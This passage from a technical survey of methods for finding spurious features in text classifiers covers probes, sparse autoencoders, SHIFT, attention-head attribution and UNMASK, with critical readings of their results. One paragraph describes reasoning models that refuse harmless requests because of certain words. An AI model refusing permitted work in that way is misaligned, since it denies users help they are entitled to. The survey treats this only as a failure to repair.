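The combination clearly helped with ratings, though every review in the test set contained a rating. The HANS result is harder to interpret. The "influence only" row treats all words in a retrieved pair as equally important, so its 32% mostly reflects how many words the two sentences share. The study gives no such baseline for retrieval by similarity. If retrieval by similarity finds pairs with more overlap, part of its higher score comes from the pairs rather than the highlights. Also, a shared word at the top suggests overlap only to someone who is already considering it.

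The method did find some features that nobody had specified in advance. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the researchers saw no pattern from the influential examples alone. After highlighting, the top tokens (excluding known hate terms) were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions on tweets containing it, and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. The exclamation mark looks like a real artefact, but "white" and "trash" together may be a legitimate clue, because "white trash" is an insult.

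In BoolQ, the training examples that most influenced a question like "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" tended to share its structure, "Is X the same as Y?". Pezeshkpour and colleagues rewrote such questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. Highlighting single words in the test question would have done little to reveal this problem.

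Nine graduate students in machine learning also used the methods. Each saw ten misclassified film reviews per method and had to name the planted words, which were adjectives, first names or pronouns. They could try their own inputs on the model.

| What students saw | Planted words identified | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlights in the test review (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
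| Highlights in influential reviews | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Only nine people took part, but they succeeded less than half the time on word biases, which is discouraging for anything subtler. Most students gave up early when they saw only the influential reviews. Better settings might have helped. Pezeshkpour and colleagues got an accuracy of only 12 to 13% in an experiment with single tokens planted in SST-2, which Bastings and colleagues blame on averaging gradients.

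Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a good validation set, with texts where a still unknown shortcut causes problems. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) later extended the approach to images. It planted a patch in training images, and the attribution to the patch rose as more images contained it and the model came to rely on it.

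### Larger language models

A generative language model can classify by writing the label as its next token, and the same gradient methods then apply to that token's logit. Other methods trace the prediction through the model's attention heads. It is less clear whether the rankings of methods found on BERT still hold. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B by masking the tokens that each ranked highest. The competing methods, including integrated gradients, gradient times input and several based on attention, all did much worse on IMDB reviews, where sentiment is spread over many words, than on a fact-recall task. The paper's own method, which passes the output's direction back through the layers, kept most of its performance. The reviews tested ordinary sentiment and not shortcuts, but a style bias is also spread over many words, so it would probably be hard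 for the older methods too.

In *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on a few openly toxic keywords in hate speech and overlooked words that mattered through context. The method still did well on a common test, because masking its top-ranked words lowered accuracy a lot. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains that an attribution's score on such tests can also improve merely because the altered text retains more of the original. Testing with planted shortcuts avoids both problems, because the tester knows which words should rank highest.

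Some recent work uses attributions to repair models without a person reading them. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) addresses models that reason in writing before they answer and may refuse harmless requests because the requests contain certain words. It holds the reasoning fixed, scores each token in a request by how much it contributes to the refusal, and uses the highest-scoring tokens to build harmless counterfactual examples.

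In *Models Know Their Shortcuts*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) present Shortcut Guardrail, which reduces a deployed classifier's reliance on shortcuts without needing its training data or a list of suspected shortcuts. They found that gradient attributions on a biased model highlight the shortcut tokens. They therefore add a small trainable module, leave the original parameters unchanged, and train the module to keep a text's internal representation similar when individual tokens are masked, which makes the classifier depend less on any one word.

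This repair improved overall and worst-group accuracy on changed data for sentiment, toxicity and natural language inference. Li and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 74.8% on CivilComments. On MNLI with planted shortcuts, the repair raised accuracy only to 32.3%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

The method targets only token-level shortcuts, so it doesn't cover length or overlap. It also has difficulty with necessary words such as "not", because the gradient alone doesn't show whether a classifier understands negation or treats it as a sign of contradiction. The repair would harm a classifier that understands negation.

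## Probes, concepts, sparse autoencoders and attention heads

Highlighting can only mark words, but a classifier may also compute properties of a whole text, such as its topic or tone. Any such properties should show up in the classifier's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Several methods search the activations for spurious features.

### Linear probes and concept vectors

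A *linear probe* tests whether a layer encodes a particular feature. For formal writing, it would work as follows:

1. Someone collects texts and marks each one as formal or informal.
2. The classifier processes the texts, and a program saves the activations $h$ of one layer.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict the mark from the activations alone:

$$p(\text{formal}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

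4. Its accuracy on new texts, compared with guessing, shows how well the layer encodes formality.

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction $v$ in the space of activations, computed from the same data. The classic version uses the probe's weights $w$, while the later signal CAV uses the covariance between the activations and the mark. The product $\nabla_h f(h)\cdot v$ estimates how the classifier's score $f$ would change if the layer's activations $h$ shifted slightly in the direction of more formal text.

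Both methods work for any feature that people can annotate, including length and word overlap. But a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model relies on the feature, as Joshi and colleagues' experiment with word overlap showed. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models trained for natural language inference encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require. The extent was similar when training started from random word embeddings, so pretrained embeddings can't be the whole explanation.

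### Artefacts the model had never learned

A probe can also succeed when the layer doesn't encode the feature separately. Suppose the last layer of a toxicity classifier encodes only its verdict, which is always correct. Half the comments in the audit data mention a certain group, and 80% of those are toxic, compared with 20% of the others. Because of this correlation in the audit data, a probe that answers "mentions the group" exactly when a comment is toxic will be right 80% of the time. For the same reason, the CAV for the group will point in the direction of toxicity, so moving along it will change the verdict.

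Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, deliberately produced this error with photographs of skin lesions. They trained a network on pictures without the outline of a microscope lens, then added the outline to some of the melanoma pictures used for the audit. The network therefore could not have learned to treat the outline as a sign of melanoma. Yet as the correlation between the outline and melanoma in the audit data rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the outline rose to as much as 12% of the total over 18 concepts, when an even split would give each concept 5.6%. The two CAV scores stayed high throughout.

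They repeated the test with a network that did rely on the microscope artefact, and added a timestamp to pictures that already had the microscope. No training set had contained timestamps. The signal CAV gave the timestamp about 9% of the total, while the classic CAV's score ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets.

Their own method, ICON, considers all the annotated concepts and the correct label together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations into shares:

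$$1=\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\text{unexplained share}$$

ICON first uses partial least squares, a statistical technique, to find combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. When two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one with more weight in the combination. The microscope therefore receives almost none of that variance if melanoma explains the activations better. In both tests, ICON gave the unlearned artefact a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. ICON also responded to real shortcuts. Across ten networks trained with the artefact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, the artefact's share at the output rose from about zero to 43%.

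Comparing layers shows the difference between encoding a feature and relying on it. Early layers encoded the microscope whether or not the network had learned the shortcut, because the microscope was in the picture. The encoding persisted to the end in a network that had learned the shortcut, but faded out several layers before the output in the one that hadn't.

The researchers also trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, whereas a probe also attributed it to drinking and several health variables. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex didn't correlate with drinking, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to chance, which supports ICON's result.

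All of these experiments used images, so it isn't clear how well ICON would work on text. Explained variance is also a correlational measure, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming a suspected shortcut with a targeted test. If a feature and the label always coincide in the audit data, no rule for dividing the explained variance can separate them. A large unexplained share can indicate that a concept is missing from the list, but it doesn't identify the missing concept.

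### How sparse autoencoders work

Reading a network's neurons one by one doesn't produce a good list of concepts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations in more units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. From an activation vector $x$, it computes the latents $z$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

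$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active latents. Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest latents. Each text activates only a few latents, so each latent tends to specialise. Users don't have to specify the concepts beforehand.

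A language model usually names the latents afterwards, by comparing texts that activate a latent strongly with texts that don't. One latent in Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, responds to "the Eastern Roman Empire", Constantinople, and French and Spanish phrases for the Byzantine Empire. Such a latent could reveal a concept bias that no word list would cover. But some latents are narrower than their names suggest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found one for "living room" whose activation identified sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly in English, but much less accurately after translation into French.

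### SHIFT: removing irrelevant latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to find and remove a spurious feature without being told what it was. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Rank the latents by their effect on the classifier's loss $m$. The effect of a latent with activation $a$ on a text $x$ is the change from setting it to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}=m(x\mid a=0)-m(x)\approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

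The approximation covers many latents with one gradient calculation. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten steps, as integrated gradients does.
2. Have a person look at what activates each influential latent and decide whether the latent is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's last layer on the same data.

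SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession and still label every training example correctly. Methods that look for exceptions to the shortcut would have found none. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The classifiers were linear layers on top of two open language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. SHIFT found 67 influential latents in Pythia, 55 of which the researchers judged irrelevant, and 46 in Gemma, 43 of which they judged irrelevant. In the table, "gender" is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, which should be 50%.

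| Classifier | Pythia: profession / gender / worst group | Gemma: profession / gender / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9 / 87.4 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 / 87.5 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 60.1 / 67.7 | 90.2 / 50.1 / 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 54.0 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT, last layer retrained | 93.1 / 52.0 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 |
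| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 49.4 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 |

After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by how similar its activations are to a set of concept vectors, performed worse. The researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons, so neurons could not replace latents.

The main objection is that Bias in Bios is too easy. Ten of the 55 latents removed from Pythia come directly after the embedding layer, before the model has combined any words, so they can only represent single tokens. Removing just these ten gives 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to what all 55 achieve without retraining. One can even do without an SAE. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a probe on an early layer of Pythia gives 93.7% and 89.2%.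 (On the later layer that SHIFT used, accuracy is 86.5%.)

Deleting those words requires knowing that gender is the problem, which SHIFT didn't require. But a word count would have ranked "she" and "he" near the top, so the experiment shows that a person can recognise a word bias in a list of latents, but not whether SHIFT can find a bias that counting would miss.

Later work used harder data but often stopped searching for unknown features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) added Amazon reviews in which product category is correlated with sentiment. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, includes a version of the task in which a probe trained on the spurious feature selects the latents to remove. This version measures how cleanly an SAE separates a known feature from the others.

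The person in step 2 also becomes a bottleneck when there are thousands of latents to judge. In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead. It followed written guidelines to rate each latent's relevance to the task, based on the ten text passages that activated the latent most. Latents that had a clear meaning but weren't strongly relevant counted as unintended, and training penalised the classifier for using them.

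On toxic messages to a chatbot, this achieved an F1 score of 50.4, compared with 41.0 for ordinary training with early stopping and 44.8 for the best standard regularisation method. On diagnoses from conversations between doctors and patients, the new method scored 68.2 and the best alternative 65.2, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The gains suggest that many of the penalised latents were unhelpful, but they don't show which of them, if any, the original classifier had used as shortcuts.

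### When a simple baseline finds the same artefact

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve on simpler methods. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as recognising ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the activations directly, while others used up to 128 SAE latents, chosen for the largest difference in average activation between the two labels. The SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of the tasks, and adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

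At first, the latents seemed useful for finding artefacts. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, meaning a random text from one class scores higher than a random text from the other 82% of the time. This latent responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space.

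They then tried to get the same result without an SAE by running their ordinary logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and looking at where its score was highest. The highest scores were again on punctuation. Both approaches also pointed to wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but a single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

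They already knew what to look for when they tried the baseline, so the comparison somewhat favours the baseline. They also acknowledge that logistic regression produces one direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while an SAE can list several features separately. If a dataset has five artefacts, the texts with the highest regression scores may show only the strongest one.

Removing suspicious latents helped only a little. A language model ranked the latents by relevance for three tasks on which SAE probes did badly when the data changed. In two of them, keeping only the most relevant latent instead of eight raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen because of the change in data. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations weren't the main reason for the failures.

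### Searching for correlations without a label

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) describes datasets using an SAE with 65,536 latents. The method runs each text through Llama 3.3 70B and records which latents become active anywhere in the text. Because it uses Llama to analyze the texts, it needs no access to the classifier, but it also doesn't show what the classifier relies on.

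To find surprising correlations, they scored pairs of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if two latents always occur together and 0 if they are independent. Suppose each latent is active in 20 of 1,000 texts and both are active together in 10. The NPMI is then $\log 25/\log 100\approx 0.70$, so a rare combination can score high. The researchers then discarded pairs with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet".

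In one test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers added 10 texts with planted correlations to 990 ordinary ones. The planted combinations were Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and economic opinions that were both conservative and academic in tone. The SAE recovered them. A language model that was given all the texts and asked for up to ten correlations found the planted ones inconsistently, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

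In 5,000 comments from CivilComments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion, the same bias that earlier researchers had found using identity labels. When a language model checked pairs against the texts, both for these comments and for a sample of general text, the SAE's pairs were better supported than those from the language-model baseline or a topic model.

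Jiang and colleagues also traced one correlation from the data to a model's behaviour. In the training data of Tulu 3, an open chatbot, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a latent for "hope" in the responses. This was because the model that wrote the data had been instructed to include the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu learned to write the sentence too, even in answers to programming questions if the questions had several parts and featured a character. The language-model baseline did not find this correlation.

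These results may seem to contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, but the tasks and the baselines were different:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a given label, then examine what predicts it | Find any two features that occur together |
| Compared with | Logistic regression and other standard classifiers | A language model that reads the texts; a topic model on real data |
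| Result for SAEs | No consistent advantage | More reliable |

Peng and colleagues explain the mixed record of SAEs by distinguishing known concepts from unknown ones. A probe on the original activations has an advantage when the concept is known, because an SAE's reconstruction loses information. When the concept is unknown, an SAE can provide a list of candidate concepts, which a probe can't.

That explains most of the disagreement but not the punctuation artefact, which logistic regression could reveal even though nobody had specified it in advance. Having a label probably matters more in this case, because logistic regression needs one to find a direction to inspect. Without a label, there are nearly 1.9 billion pairs of the 61,521 named latents to search.

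A text classifier always comes with labels, so the negative result is more relevant to finding its spurious features. The positive result matters for correlations between features, such as those in the Tulu data. Neither study compared SAEs with both kinds of baseline on the same planted correlations. Jiang and colleagues mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, for tasks that needed a language model, so a newer model might close the gap.

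### Attention heads that decide early

An *attention head* is a component of a language model that copies information from some tokens to others. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* studies how these heads in a GPT-2 classifier handle actors' names planted in film reviews. A planted name occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews.

To locate the shortcut, the researchers replaced the name with a random one and swapped the activations of individual components between the two versions of the review. A few heads in the last layers had most of the direct effect on the label. These heads attended strongly to the actor's name and pushed the prediction towards one label, regardless of the rest of the review.

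As a check, they took reviews with a random name and inserted only the activations that the planted name produced along this route. The name of an actor associated with negative reviews had lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. The inserted activations alone lowered it by 11.0 points, so the route accounts for more than half of the effect.

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) uses this finding to score tokens. For token $i$, it computes

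$$\mathrm{HTA}(i)=\sum_{\text{heads}}A_i\cdot \mathrm{LD}(x_iW_{VO})$$

$A_i$ is how strongly the head, at the position where the model predicts the label, attends to the token. $W_{VO}$ is the matrix the head applies to the token's activation $x_i$, and $\mathrm{LD}$ is how much the result favours one label over the other. The sum covers only the heads with a large effect on the label.

HTA separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA's scores for the two kinds of name were further apart than LIME's, which makes it easier to set a threshold. HTA needs only one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average accuracy lost to a misleading name from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point.

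This evidence covers only word bias. The researchers compared scores for names whose positions they already knew, which is easier than finding an unknown shortcut. They also warn that a model can collect information about a whole sentence in its last token, so HTA might highlight a full stop. A style bias could easily produce that result, and the highlighted full stop would not help the reader identify the bias.

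### Concepts fitted to one classifier

General-purpose SAEs learn thousands of concepts that have nothing to do with a given classification task. ClassifSAE, from Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, instead trains an SAE on the classifier's own dataset. A small second classifier learns at the same time to reproduce the original classifier's predictions from a subset of the latents. The training loss has three parts:

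$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first rewards a good reconstruction, the second rewards agreement with the original predictions, and the third penalises latents that are active in more than about 10% of the texts. Only the latents in the subset count as concepts.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary SAE and three other concept methods on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method looked for 20 concepts. "Label flips" below is how often removing an active concept changes the prediction. "Similarity" is how alike the texts that activate a concept are, according to a separate language model. Each cell gives the BERT average, then the Llama 3.1 8B average.

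| Method | Label flips | Similarity | Texts activating a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.5% / 3.7% | 0.01 / 0.04 | 100% / 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% / 2.4% | 0.25 / 0.39 | 38% / 25% |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% / 7.3% | 0.18 / 0.10 | 39% / 61% |
| Ordinary SAE | 2.0% / 16.0% | 0.31 / 0.07 | 20% / 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% / 17.6% | 0.45 / 0.37 | 10% / 10% |

HI-Concept's training directly rewards concepts that affect the prediction. The concepts it found in BERT were by far the most influential, but they were active in many dissimilar texts and would be hard to name. ClassifSAE is a better compromise between influence and interpretability when someone has to read the results.

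None of the datasets had a planted shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether ClassifSAE would find one. The similarity score may even count against some spurious features. A latent for formal writing would be active in texts on many subjects, and a model that compares meanings would probably score those texts as dissimilar.

### Bias types, access and labour

The clearest gains over word-level methods are for style and concept bias. Jiang and colleagues looked for correlations, and also for latents that were more frequent in one set of texts than in another. When the sets differed in tone, the top five latents matched the true difference with an average score of 0.8, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. For casual writing, the top latent was "casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". A developer could use the same method to compare the texts with each label. The latents'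 names need checking, because the top latent for an imaginative tone was about groups of people telling stories.

Evidence for structural bias covers only some kinds of formatting, such as the final full stop and the lists in Tulu's prompts. An SAE embedding records that a concept occurs in a text, but not how often or in what order, so it is poorly suited to detecting length bias or patterns of several words. The evidence for relational bias comes from probes, which can test for word overlap once someone has thought to look for it.

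| Method | Access | Work for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, CAVs, ICON | The classifier's activations | Annotate every suspected feature; ICON needs a few hundred examples |
| SHIFT | Weights, gradients and SAEs for the same model | Judge each influential latent |
| SAE embeddings | The texts and any model that has an SAE | Read the top differences or pairs |
| HTA | Weights of a generative language model | Read the tokens with high scores |
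| ClassifSAE | Activations and predictions for 10,000 to 100,000 texts | Name about 20 concepts |

If a classifier is available only through a company's interface, SAE embeddings are the only option in the table, and they describe only the data. SHIFT also needs SAEs trained for the model. Ready-made SAEs exist for some open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but further training of the whole model could change its activations enough to make these SAEs less accurate. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the last layer. ClassifSAE avoids it by training a new SAE on the finished classifier, which took less than three minutes for BERT and about 14 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B on one graphics card.

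## Proposing features with a language model and testing them by editing the text

Even if a classifier is available only through a company's interface, a developer can change a text, submit both versions and compare the outputs. This gives better evidence of reliance than a correlation does. A correlation compares texts that have a feature $W$ with other texts that lack it:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid W=0]$$

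Here $f(X)$ is the classifier's score for text $X$. The two groups of texts may differ in many other ways. The *average treatment effect* compares two versions of each text, $X(1)$ and $X(0)$, that differ only in the feature:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X(1))-f(X(0))]$$

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compared the two measures on DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. It used a series of samples of IMDB reviews, with long reviews positive more often in each successive sample. By the first measure, length seemed to have a growing influence on the classifier, because the longer reviews really were more positive. But when GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to change their length, the classifier's average score barely moved.

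The difficulty is that a dataset contains only one version of each text, so the other has to come from somewhere else.

### Matched sentences and hand-written edits

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked for the missing version among the other sentences in the dataset. For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, their program searches for the sentence $s^*$ without $w$ whose wording is most similar around that position. It then compares the labels, which are 1 for positive and −1 for negative:

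$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\ni w}(y_s-y_{s^*})$$

"It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, so this pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". "Under the direction of Spielberg" and its match, "under the direction of Kevin", both come from positive sentences, so that pair adds 0 to the sum for "Spielberg".

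The formula uses only the human labels, so it estimates whether a word matters for the correct answer, not whether a classifier relies on it. Wang and Culotta did, however, choose candidate words by their weight in a simple classifier.

Good matches are often missing, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to separate spurious from genuine words, using $\tau_w$, the quality of the matches and a few other measurements. People had to label between 113 and 264 words per dataset to train it, and it reached an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82 on four datasets of reviews, comments and tweets. Removing the words it rated most likely to be spurious raised the text classifier's AUC by up to 20 points on film-review sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, but lowered it by about as much where the word pointed to the right one.

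People can also write the edited versions. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes, which took about five minutes per review. These edits change the text relevant to sentiment and leave spurious features in place, so a classifier that relies on those features will keep predicting the original label. An LSTM trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. BERT, trained on the same reviews, scored 87.4% and 82.2%.

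Such a test can reveal a problem without identifying the feature responsible. To find candidate features, Kaushik and colleagues inspected the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier. "Romantic" counted towards a positive label and "horror" towards a negative one. Both words lost their influence when the training data included the revised reviews, because the workers had not changed the films' genres.

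Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, warn that workers editing text often rely on simple patterns and change only a few of the relevant features. A test built from their edits then covers only those features.

### How UNMASK works

In UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, language models take over both the guessing and the editing. The procedure has six stages:

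1. *Propose.* GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. MNLI gave 625 candidates.
2. *Repair and merge.* A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites those that don't. Merging near-duplicates left 172 rules for MNLI.
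3. *Filter.* A program tests every rule against every label on 70% of the examples, with false-discovery control, and repeats the test on the other 30%. It drops rules with an odds ratio below 1.5 and keeps the ten best that don't overlap too much.
4. *Screen.* The program takes texts where the rule is true but the label is not the one the rule goes with. If the classifier predicts the rule's label more often there than on texts without the feature, the rule goes on to the next stage.
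5. *Edit.* GPT-4o removes the feature from texts that have it, keeping the correct label. The rule itself confirms that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new text without seeing the intended answer, and any rejected edit goes back to GPT-4o with feedback.
6. *Retrain.* The rules divide the training data into groups, which the developer can balance.

For a rule that goes with label $y_k$, the effect of one edit is the change in the classifier's probability for that label:

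$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y_k\mid x)$$

UNMASK counts a classifier as relying on a feature if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. A full run on MNLI costs just under $10 in language model calls.

### The ten MNLI features

Every rule passed the screening stage for both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits then gave these results:

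| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT's average change, points | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
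| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
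| Absolutes in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not lead to reliance. That may well be true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it. BERT's probability fell by almost as much as it did for negation words, which were counted as a feature BERT relies on. The main difference is that the negation test had 421 pairs and this one had 27. With an effect of this size, a test with 27 pairs would be significant at the 1% level only about 15% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 120 pairs.

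The contrast between the two models is more convincing. The same edits to the three features that only BERT relied on changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 percentage points on average in each of the three training runs.

The absolute sizes of the changes are harder to trust. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MNLI edits and found that the correct label had arguably shifted in five, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the correct label, even a perfect classifier could show an average fall of up to 10 points. The classifiers had also trained on the original pairs, which may have made them more confident about those pairs than about the edited ones. A control edit that rewords the text but keeps the feature would show how much of the fall comes from such causes, but UNMASK has none. Both problems affect BERT and RoBERTa alike, so the comparison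 between them is more reliable.

Some edits probably make the effect look too small. In one example, the hypothesis "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" became "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot use the pagoda form". The negation rule's list of 21 words doesn't include "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed.

Finding overlap and negation in MNLI was also an easy test of the first stage, because GPT-4o's training data probably included papers about these artefacts. Ravuru and Srivastava tried the open model gpt-oss-120b in place of GPT-4o, and it proposed nine of the same ten features.

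### Toxic comments and balanced groups

On CivilComments, six of UNMASK's ten rules contained identity words. Together, these rules covered six of the eight identities that annotators had recorded, all except male and female, although UNMASK was not given those annotations. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the identities. A rule can combine many religious or ethnic terms that would each rank too low to appear in a list of single words.

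Both classifiers relied on all ten features. The probability of "toxic" fell by between 24 points (interjections) and 67 points (insults such as "idiot" and "stupid"). A toxicity classifier arguably should look for insults, but UNMASK has no stage that judges whether a feature is relevant to the task.

The sizes are also upper limits, because an edit normally removes every listed feature in the text. If a comment insults a religious group, the edit may delete both the insult and the group's name, and the whole fall then counts for each rule. In a stricter test that removed one feature at a time, all ten except interjections still passed for BERT.

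To use the rules for a repair, a program sorts the training comments into four groups per rule, according to whether the rule is true and whether the comment is toxic. It draws the same number of comments from each group, so the rule no longer predicts the label, and pools the samples from all the rules. Deep Feature Reweighting then retrains only the classifier's last layer on this balanced data. The method normally needs people to label the groups. The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy over sixteen groups, with the standard deviation over three runs:

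| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 58.97 ± 1.32% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80 ± 6.91% |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.10 ± 4.21% |
| PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.19 ± 0.85% |
| UNMASK, all ten rules | 70.67 ± 2.79% |
| UNMASK, the nine that passed the stricter test | 71.84 ± 1.94% |
| Hand-labelled groups, from earlier work | 70.1% |

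UNMASK's rules therefore worked about as well as hand-labelled groups. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute UNMASK's 3.65-point lead over the filtered PMI words to better proposals, but only UNMASK's rules had gone through the editing stage. Without that stage, UNMASK keeps all ten rules and its lead is 2.5 points, less than the standard deviation of its runs. Dropping the one rule that failed the editing stage gained only 1.2 points, so there is also little evidence that the stage improved the repair.

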